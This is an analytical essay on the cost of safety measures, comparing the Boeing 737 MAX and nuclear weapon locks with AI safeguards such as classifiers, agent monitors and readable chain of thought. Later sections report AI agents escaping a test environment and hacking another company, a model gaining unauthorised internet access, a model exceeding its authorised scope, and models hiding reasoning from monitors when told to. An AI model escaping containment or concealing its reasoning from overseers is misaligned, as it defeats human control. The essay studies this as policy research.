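Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, so a single sensor was acceptable. The classification depended on pilots responding correctly within a few seconds (federal guidance assumed four). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee acting as an authorized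 representative agreed. In 2015, another such representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the design did not change.

In March 2016 the program's leaders approved a stronger version of MCAS that could move the tail about four times as far at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual, and the agency's officials agreed without knowing about the stronger version. The committee found it unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

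The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The day before, another crew on the same aircraft had survived the same fault because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the tail's motor.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did on 13 March. MAX flights resumed in the United States in December 2020.

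The safer version of MCAS was cheap compared with a new airplane. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and Boeing's fix made the software compare the two and stopped it from activating repeatedly. Boeing also eventually recommended simulator training. It estimated that the grounding cost about $20 billion, so cutting these corners was a bad deal even for its shareholders. In the first section's terms, this looks like a miscalculation that competition made more likely. Managers were also rewarded long before the costs appeared. Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock after the first flight in 2016, partly to thank him for keeping to schedule.

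Competition explains why Boeing hurried the 737 MAX, but not the whole failure. The Airbus A320neo was also an old design with new engines, and it had no comparable pair of crashes.

### A regulator that depends on the maker

The committee found four cases in which Boeing's authorized representatives knew something important about the MAX and did not tell the FAA. At least four of the representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result. Some of these omissions broke no rules, because Boeing did not have to report everything it learned. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. The committee's staff were arguing for tighter oversight, but much of their evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and test records.

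Unlike Volkswagen, which cheated on a test, Boeing mostly influenced which tests took place. The relevant FAA officials did not know that MCAS had been strengthened, so they could not examine the new version. *Bounding the Black Box* says that no airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. That can be true even of the MAX, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. The error was in the design, which the people checking the software's reliability took as given.

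*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, concludes that auditors must be fully independent of the companies they check. Independent engineers would not have had to worry about their careers at Boeing. But Boeing's own engineers, who had the simulator and the sensor data, were among the first to see the danger. An outsider without that information would probably have missed it.

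Congress tried to address both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law limits what the FAA may delegate on safety-critical systems, makes manufacturers disclose more about those systems, and protects whistleblowers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports that the law also requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments and test how pilots respond.

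The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, and CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls it the first airliner approved under the full 2020 law. Boeing flew it for more than 2,000 hours during certification. Congress had still exempted the MAX 10 from the law's requirement for a modern system that sorts cockpit warnings. In return, Boeing had to add a better check on angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false alarms. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that existing MAX aircraft must have both by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash. Airlines had ordered 1,555 of the new model, so the crashes did not drive them away from Boeing permanently.

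The FAA has also returned some delegated work to Boeing. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, after finding production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it, and the FAA capped production. It later let Boeing issue some certificates again, and in July 2026, after an eight-month review, it restored the authority in full (Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Boeing's employees are again responsible for checking that each finished aircraft matches the approved design. That check could catch missing bolts, but not a flaw in the approved design itself, such as MCAS.

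## Safety against military readiness: locks on nuclear weapons

Boeing had to satisfy a regulator before it could sell an airliner. A state arming against an enemy has no regulator with authority over both sides, and no customers who might pay more for a safer weapon. For the state, the main drawback of a safeguard is lost *readiness*, a force's ability to act as soon as it gets the order, rather than the expense. A safeguard that slows a weapon down, or sometimes stops it from working, could leave a state weaker in war if its enemy doesn't adopt one too.

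Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of the conflict between safety and readiness. Troops must always be able to fire them when the president gives the order, and nothing else must ever set them off. American weapon designers call this pair of demands *always/never*. Locking a bomb in a vault and keeping the key in another city stops a mutinous officer from using it, but also stops troops from using it during a surprise attack. A bomb on an aircraft at the end of a runway is available to troops during a surprise attack, but also to a mutinous officer.

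A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that blocks the use of a nuclear weapon until someone with authority releases the code. It is an add-on device that guards against unauthorized use, but it does not make a bomb safer in an accident such as an aircraft fire. Other engineers developed the protections against accidents, which have a separate history.

### American weapons in allied hands

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war, and some allied aircraft on alert carried them. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons. Late that year a group from Congress inspected 15 installations in eight countries. Chet Holifield, who led the group, later told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the Americans had only "token custody" and that friendly nations held the weapons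 for all practical purposes. He feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and something like a colonels' revolt.

Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested a lock whose master control would stay with Americans, and the committee recommended it to President Kennedy. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a military task force found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but recommended steps to stop anyone from seizing those assigned to allies.

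### The readiness objection

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". This is true of a lock by itself, which can only stop a weapon from firing. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that a device rushed into service could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". He expected communications to be poor in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, troops elsewhere would have weapons they could not use. Holifield had the same worry, because he knew of one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

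Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state has 1,000 locked weapons and each lock has a 2 per cent chance of jamming, independently of the others. About 20 weapons would fail, a small loss for a force that size. Now suppose that the locks never jam, but all of them need a code from one headquarters, which the enemy has a 2 per cent chance of destroying before it can send the code. The average loss is still 20 weapons, but it now comes from a 2 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. An enemy who knows this has a reason to strike the headquarters first. Lemnitzer's objection therefore applied mainly to the system for sending codes, and much less to the lock.

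Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had already offered an answer in a memo of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He wrote that any level of command could hold the codes, and that in an emergency higher command could release them to the American officer guarding the weapons, restoring the readiness that existed before the locks. The president could therefore control how much readiness the locks took away by deciding who held the codes, and when.

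Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a single deranged person and would deter troops from firing without orders. He did not think the locks could yet fully protect a weapon that an organized group had captured. He also reported general agreement that they would not make weapons less reliable, but some early models failed without warning and left crews unable to unlock their weapons.

The memo gave the cost and completion date of five programs.

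| Weapons that would get locks | Total cost ($ million) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | 2.9 | June 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces, except those for British forces in Britain | 8.1 | October 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces | 10.2 | December 1963 |
| The above, plus most weapons for American forces in NATO | 15.2 | March 1964 |
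| The above, plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | 23.4 | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the last program on 6 June 1962. More than half of its cost, $13.2 million, paid for locks on weapons that only Americans would handle. Holifield's committee, which had originally asked for locks, now thought the president was going too far. It saw no need for them on American ships, where they might cause delay, and Lemnitzer agreed. Administration officials wanted uniform rules across NATO, and allies might have been insulted if only their weapons had locks.

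Wiesner called the cost "relatively small", and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission paid it, so the armed services spent none of their own money. In March 1963 the program received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council memorandum *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

The locks also benefited the generals. Kennedy had held back weapons from the allies, and plans for the locks removed his reason for doing so. Wider deployment may have offset some of the gain in safety, much as Peltzman thought drivers with seat belts took more risks. If a lock makes officials willing to keep weapons at more bases, each weapon is safer but there are more places where something can go wrong.

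### Strategic Air Command and the eight zeros

Kennedy's order covered only weapons sent to NATO commands. It left out the bombers and missiles that Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept at home, and SAC cared more about speed than any other command. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department, describes how SAC put a growing share of its force on 15-minute alert in the late 1950s. SAC resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years.

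Strategic Air Command (SAC) had a coded lock on its Minuteman missiles, but Bruce Blair claimed in a 2004 essay that the code was no secret. He wrote that it was eight zeros until 1977 because SAC worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. Blair was a former Minuteman launch officer who later directed a study of nuclear command and control for Congress, according to the National Park Service. The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee that it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

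Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual gives all zeros as the normal setting, and he found no mention of an unlock code in the launch instructions of the time. According to SAC's official history for 1977, SAC modified its equipment to remove the launch centers' "independent launch capability". From then on, a crew needed a code that only higher command could send.

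Blair campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons and had an interest in embarrassing the Air Force, but SAC's history does not depend on his opinions. Whether the working code was zeros remains in dispute, since the Air Force could argue that zeros were the normal setting and not the working code. The history is good evidence for the more important point that before 1977 crews already had the code they needed to launch. The main barrier to an unauthorized launch was a rule that two people had to be present.

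SAC fixed this to save money, and the risk of mutiny had little to do with it. It wanted to employ fewer missile crews, so each crew would have to go on duty more often. To make this bearable, SAC decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That weakened the two-person rule, so SAC needed a lock that worked. Wiesner's answer to the readiness objection had been the freedom to choose who held the codes. For fifteen years, it seems, that freedom let SAC have a lock that did not reduce readiness but gave almost no protection.

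### Fires and crashes

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding with full force. Bombers also crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. In both accidents the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

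For years the weapons laboratories had put the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a million. In 1968 Bill Stevens became the first head of nuclear safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts. He noticed that nobody had said what the figure referred to. If it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 had about a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion. Past accidents were too few to confirm the estimate. Twenty-three weapons had been in fires without a nuclear explosion, but even if each had a one in ten chance of causing one, there was a 9 per cent chance that none of them would.

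A new standard in 1968 limited the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. By 1972 Sandia's engineers had developed devices to keep a damaged weapon inert and recommended an explosive that was much harder to set off by accident.

Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in September 1973. He read the accident reports, which he said "scared the hell out of" him, and required the new devices in every new design. The Air Force accepted them as long as they needed no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money. The first bomb with the new devices entered service in 1976.

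In 1974 Peurifoy proposed modifying or retiring the old weapons, but Sandia's managers objected that this would imply the laboratory had made mistakes and would take money from research. His boss, Glenn Fowler, then warned Washington about the weapons in a letter. Don Cotter, a senior official and former Sandia engineer, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The Defense Department commissioned studies. Over the next decade Peurifoy's group gave about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, using burned circuit boards as evidence.

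Cost contributed to this delay at least as much as readiness did. Modifying the two most common Air Force bombs would have cost about $360 million, less than 4 per cent of what the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend on equipping B-52s with cruise missiles. That year the Pentagon agreed to modify some old weapons, provided this did not interfere with buying new ones. Work on the Mark 28 bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of funds. The old bombs stayed in use without the improvement, like the power plants built before the scrubber rule.

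In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. Roger Batzel, who directed one of the weapons laboratories, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that a different wind could have caused something "worse than Chernobyl". The Air Force replied that it had improved its fire precautions and would soon retire the remaining weapons.

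In 1988 the Energy Department, which now ran the laboratories, asked for a review of its safety management. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House official, led it. He found that SAC still loaded about a thousand short-range missiles from Fowler's list onto bombers on alert. His briefings in Washington changed nothing either. In spring 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, and Peurifoy briefed him on the problem for thirty minutes. Glenn told the energy secretary, James Watkins, who had not heard of it, and Watkins told the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. In May 1990 Congress held hearings and the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles. Cheney ordered the missiles off alert in June and made the order permanent in December, sixteen years after Fowler's letter.

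Officials at several levels had blocked the change. Peurifoy said he had disagreed more with Sandia's senior managers and the Energy Department than with the military. The delay ended when the warning reached a cabinet secretary who would have to answer for an accident and had no stake in earlier decisions. The easing of the Cold War also helped. Moe thought resistance had been stronger in the 1970s, when there were many more old weapons to fix or do without.

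### Why the Soviet threat did not stop the locks

In one important case, the United States gave up safety for speed when threatened, as some people fear states competing over AI will do. After 1945 civilians had custody of its atomic bombs, so the military could not use them without another agency's cooperation. Wainstein and colleagues say that the government defended this arrangement rigidly at first, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as operational needs and the Soviet threat grew.

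The locks survived the same threat partly because they cost so little. Separate custody takes weapons away from troops who might need them within minutes, whereas a lock lets the troops keep them. In the first section's symbols, *c* was small, and *h* was large because a nuclear war that began with an unauthorized launch would kill Americans as well as foreigners. Adopting the locks was therefore worthwhile for the United States whatever Moscow did. This reasoning depends on the codes arriving in time, so money spent on better communications should count as part of the cost of the locks.

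It also helped that one person could order the change. A president can impose a common rule on all American forces, whereas shipowners needed a law to make them all buy double hulls together. The history of SAC shows the limits of this power. Kennedy's order did not mention SAC's weapons, and the officers whose forces would have become less ready decided for themselves how far to go.

Each side also benefited from the other's locks, because a rebellious officer on either side could start a war between them. Each therefore had a reason to share what it knew about preventing unauthorized use, although a state normally wants its rival's weapons to work badly. American officials spoke publicly about the locks within months of Kennedy's order. In a 1971 agreement, each government promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use as it saw fit, without inspections.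 The Soviet Union's own methods included keeping many warheads away from their missiles under separate guard.

There is no good public evidence that Washington gave Moscow the design of a lock, and it is unclear how much American officials said in private. Sharing a design could have revealed something about American weapons. It might also have made Moscow more confident in its control of its own warheads and so led it to keep more of them on alert, as the locks had helped Washington to do in Europe. After 1991 the United States supplied Russia with containers, protective blankets and safer rail cars for moving warheads, and in December 1994 the two countries agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. By then Washington worried more about the theft of Russian warheads than about a Russian attack.

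## What alignment methods cost AI developers, and when developers have paid

President Kennedy saw the price of each of five programs for locking nuclear weapons before he chose among them. Some AI developers now publish comparable figures for their safeguards. They mostly measure the alignment tax in *inference*, the computing needed to run a finished model for its users, and in requests that the system refuses.

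| Safeguard | Kind | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters, January 2025 | add-on device | 23.7% more inference, 0.38% more conversations refused |
| Anthropic's filters, January 2026 | add-on device | about 1% more inference, 0.05% of requests refused |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | add-on device | about 20% of the inference it monitors |
| OpenAI's interpretable research models, November 2025 | replacement design | 100 to 1,000 times the computing, both to train and to run |

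### Filters and monitors

Anthropic's filters are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most of the harm they prevent would fall on people other than Anthropic's customers, so customers notice little except the costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that the first version's costs made it less practical to deploy.

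The Anthropic team then reduced the computing the filters need by checking in two stages. A test that takes very little computing uses signals the main model already produces as it writes, and sends about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger filter. The new system needs 3.5 per cent as much computing as the old one, which would cut the original overhead of 23.7 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1 per cent. Testers also found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often.

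In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 per cent of requests with the older design to 0.05 per cent with the new one. The drop looks larger, at 87 per cent, when Anthropic compares the new rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's system for monitoring *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

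The overhead of about 20 per cent applies only to the work being monitored, so a developer that monitored a quarter of its inference would need about 5 per cent more compute in total. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so for now it is paying out of its own margin. The overhead might fall, as it did for Anthropic's filters, but the investigators have to read long records of an agent's work, and the compute this takes may be harder to reduce.

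### Models trained or built for safety

A developer can also change the model itself. The mildest way is to keep the same architecture and train the model to behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said that Astra handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. It did not say what the extra training cost, but its own tests showed no loss to customers. Buyers also have their own reason to want an agent that stays within its instructions.

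A replacement design can cost far more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports how Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build language models whose workings people could follow. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which act as connections between its parts. The researchers forced nearly all of them to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest part of a model that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. In the sparse models, that part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, and a researcher could work out what it did in about a day.

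Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think the engineering can be improved, but that these models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the method as needing substantially more computing and being hard to scale up.

The researchers therefore suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model and translated between the two, so that people could use the readable sparse model to interpret the ordinary one. Sparse models would then supplement ordinary models instead of being an uncompetitive replacement for them.

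### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or another model can check this text for signs that the system is planning something it should not do. Developers gave up almost nothing to get this safety property, because writing out the steps also made models better at hard problems. Keeping it becomes a disadvantage only when a design that writes down less of its reasoning is cheaper or more capable.

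In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that the chains of thought of several leading models were still easy to follow, but warned that changes in training or architecture could remove the opportunity to monitor them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in its technical report on the model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it wrote. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

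Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a more efficient design that does part of its reasoning outside natural language. This design, called a looped model, passes its work through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text, so it can compute more without writing more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping. A year earlier, Pachocki had described readable reasoning as valuable but "fragile" in a paper he co-wrote, according to Gizmodo.

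In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of looping on small public models. They put a hint in each question and measured how reliably another model could tell from the chain of thought whether the first had relied on it. When they told the smallest model to conceal the hint and doubled its loops from four to eight, its monitorability score on logic questions fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent. Its scores on science and engineering questions also fell, but scores on the other five kinds of task changed little. Looped models were not generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

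These models are tiny compared with Astra, so the results can't show why Astra became harder to monitor. The other main explanation is that more capable models need fewer written steps. OpenAI could restore readable reasoning by accepting a less efficient design if looping is the cause, but changing the architecture would not help much if the cause is greater capability.

Models other than Astra are also affected. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) argues that developers may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning unless they know that rivals will too. It proposes that every developer publish the same five indicators, including how legible the reasoning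 is and how much harmful behavior a monitor misses. Each indicator has appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer publishes all five.

Publication would help developers check on one another, but it does not oblige them to accept the drawbacks of alignment methods. OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew criticism for it and released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

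### Do safety rules add only 1 or 2 per cent?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would not make the United States lose an AI race with China, partly because they would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. A reply, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, traces this estimate to findings by METR and Apollo, two organizations that test AI models. They estimated that internal testing costs around $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion spent on training runs. Alexander's estimate therefore allows for rules that cost 10 to 20 times as much as this testing.

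The reply's author accepts that the direct cost is small but argues that lost speed matters more. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, yet the author thinks it slows the business by much more than that. Rules could likewise delay each round of experiments or deter talented recruits. This is plausible, but the author gives no measure of the delay at Facebook and concedes that the delay may be worth it if lawyers prevent enough trouble.

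The estimate also depends on which rules people have in mind. Alexander thought that a later round, with independent audits and checks on the location of chips, might add another 1 per cent. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that checking locations would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centers. Another pointed out that a cap on the computing used for training would cost developers more as they bought more computers. Alexander's figure is reasonable for testing and reporting, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of rules that make developers wait.

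### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rulebook, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes explicit the fear of adopting a safety measure alone, since a pause would set the company back most when a rival was close behind.

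OpenAI did pause some training that summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but by the end of August it had also paused some of its riskier training. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

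In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. By then OpenAI had cut off internet access and fixed weaknesses that its own agents had found in tests. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported several other weaknesses from an earlier review. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

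The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of a year. They stopped only some of OpenAI's work, so the company as a whole lost less than 7 per cent of a year's work. Even so, the pauses support the reply to Alexander, because the delay a safeguard causes can be a much greater burden than its expense.

OpenAI also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a model is a larger sacrifice than a short pause, but customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, and OpenAI had legal reasons for caution after its agents had broken into another company's systems. This is therefore weak evidence that a developer will give up revenue when only outsiders would be harmed. The decision to release Astra is more informative on this point,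 because OpenAI kept the more capable model and paid for extra monitoring despite the loss of readable reasoning.

Some executives and employees wanted developers to slow down together. In a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither company could coordinate the industry's pace alone, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary.

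### Laws, promises and insurance

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest legal force of any current outside pressure on AI developers. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Like the rule for oil tankers, the Act sets conditions for market access, so it covers American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. It does not require any particular alignment method, so a developer can comply without keeping its models' reasoning readable. The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening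 job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

In the United States, binding rules come mainly from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These fines are small for such companies, so the law probably works more through publicity. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

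The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Carmakers kept their promise on automatic braking, but that promise came with a numerical test and published results. The accord's effect may depend on whether the auditors publish anything comparable.

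Insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability coverage. Specialist insurers sell policies for narrower losses, such as a chatbot's mistakes. OpenAI had reportedly arranged coverage of up to $300 million by late 2025, though that figure is disputed.

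An insurance exclusion leaves the developer to pay any claims itself, but insurers then have no reason to inspect the developer's work the way Hartford inspected boilers.

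## Does the record carry over to AI alignment? The argument premise by premise

For now, each AI developer decides how much of the alignment tax to pay. The history of other industries gives some grounds for predicting what developers will decide, through an argument with four premises:

1. Some alignment methods will carry a safety cost.
2. Competing firms have seldom borne such costs alone unless buyers, insurers or the firm itself gained.
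3. Where none of them gained, a common rule usually followed visible harm and took years.
4. AI developers are like those firms in the relevant ways.

The conclusion is that costly alignment methods will spread only if they become cheap or a rule requires them of every developer.

This conclusion is stronger than the premises support. "Seldom" and "usually" describe tendencies, and a tendency can't establish an "only if." It also leaves out the exceptions in premise 2. A method could spread while still expensive because customers wanted it, as Mercedes buyers wanted airbags at $800 or more. A more defensible conclusion is that costly methods probably won't spread unless they become cheap, someone with money wants them, or a rule requires them.

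### Would developers pay alone?

Premise 1 holds if some methods cost something, and some do. Anthropic's filters add about 1 per cent to the computing needed for inference, while OpenAI's interpretable models need at least 100 times as much computing as ordinary models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that American and Chinese developers already keep the alignment tax as low as they can, citing laboratories that closed their safety teams. These closures are weak evidence, because a laboratory can close a team and move its work elsewhere.

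Lost time is also part of the tax, but slowing down may delay a developer less than one would expect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers whose stock of computing doubles every six months. A developer that cuts the share it spends on making AI more capable from 50 to 25 per cent takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to reach the same goal. The delay is only about four months because the developer's computing keeps growing, but that is still serious for a firm whose rival is three months behind.

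According to *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, Alfred Nobel found in 1867 that mixing nitroglycerin with a kind of powdery earth made it slightly less powerful but far safer, and his factories were soon making thousands of tons a year. Dynamite won quickly without a rule, but this doesn't contradict premise 2 because dynamite, like the stable explosives in the first section, protected its own buyers.

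Drug companies gain a great deal from being first to market, yet they do not generally race to cut safety testing. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and buyers make drug companies pay for their failures. They argue that these pressures are weaker for AI because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on other people, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. They also concede that being first may not be worth much, since later entrants can copy the leader's research, in which case developers would lose less by being careful.

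### How long a common rule takes

The table collects dates from the earlier cases. A design counts as available once somebody was selling it or had put it into use.

| Safer design | Available | Rule | Near-universal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic couplers, American railroads | 1873 | 1893 | 1900 |
| Airbags, new American cars | 1974 | 1991 | 1997 |
| Catalytic converters, new American cars | 1975 | 1970 | 1981 |
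| HFC-134a in place of a CFC, industrial countries | 1990 | 1987 | 1995 (end of CFC production) |
| Gasoline without lead, American cars | before 1924 | 1973 | 1996 |
| Double-hulled tankers | before 1990 | 1990 | 2010–15 |
| Scrubbers, American coal plants | 1926 (London) | 1971 | not reached, as old plants were exempt |

Where industry complied fully, compliance took between six and about 25 years after the rule. The wait for a rule varied more. Congress required couplers 20 years after they became available and airbags 17 years after, but governments regulated car exhaust and CFCs before the safer product was ready, which saved a decade or more.

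These dates mostly refer to new products, and old ones stay in use. American regulators required electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, on all new passenger cars from 2012. Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) reports a forecast that it would take until 2029 for 95 per cent of registered vehicles to have the system or to have been sold with it as an option. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once. Safety improvements should therefore spread much faster in AI than in cars, except in models that people have downloaded and run themselves.

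Whether this is fast enough depends on the pace of AI. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The shortest lag in the table between a rule and full compliance is four times as long. The scenario is an illustration, though. If the same progress took 20 years, legislators would have about as much time as they had with couplers.

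AI laws have come sooner than we would expect from the table. The European Union and California have binding rules in force in 2026, before any AI disaster, although complying with these rules costs much less than giving up a more capable design.

### Rules without a disaster first

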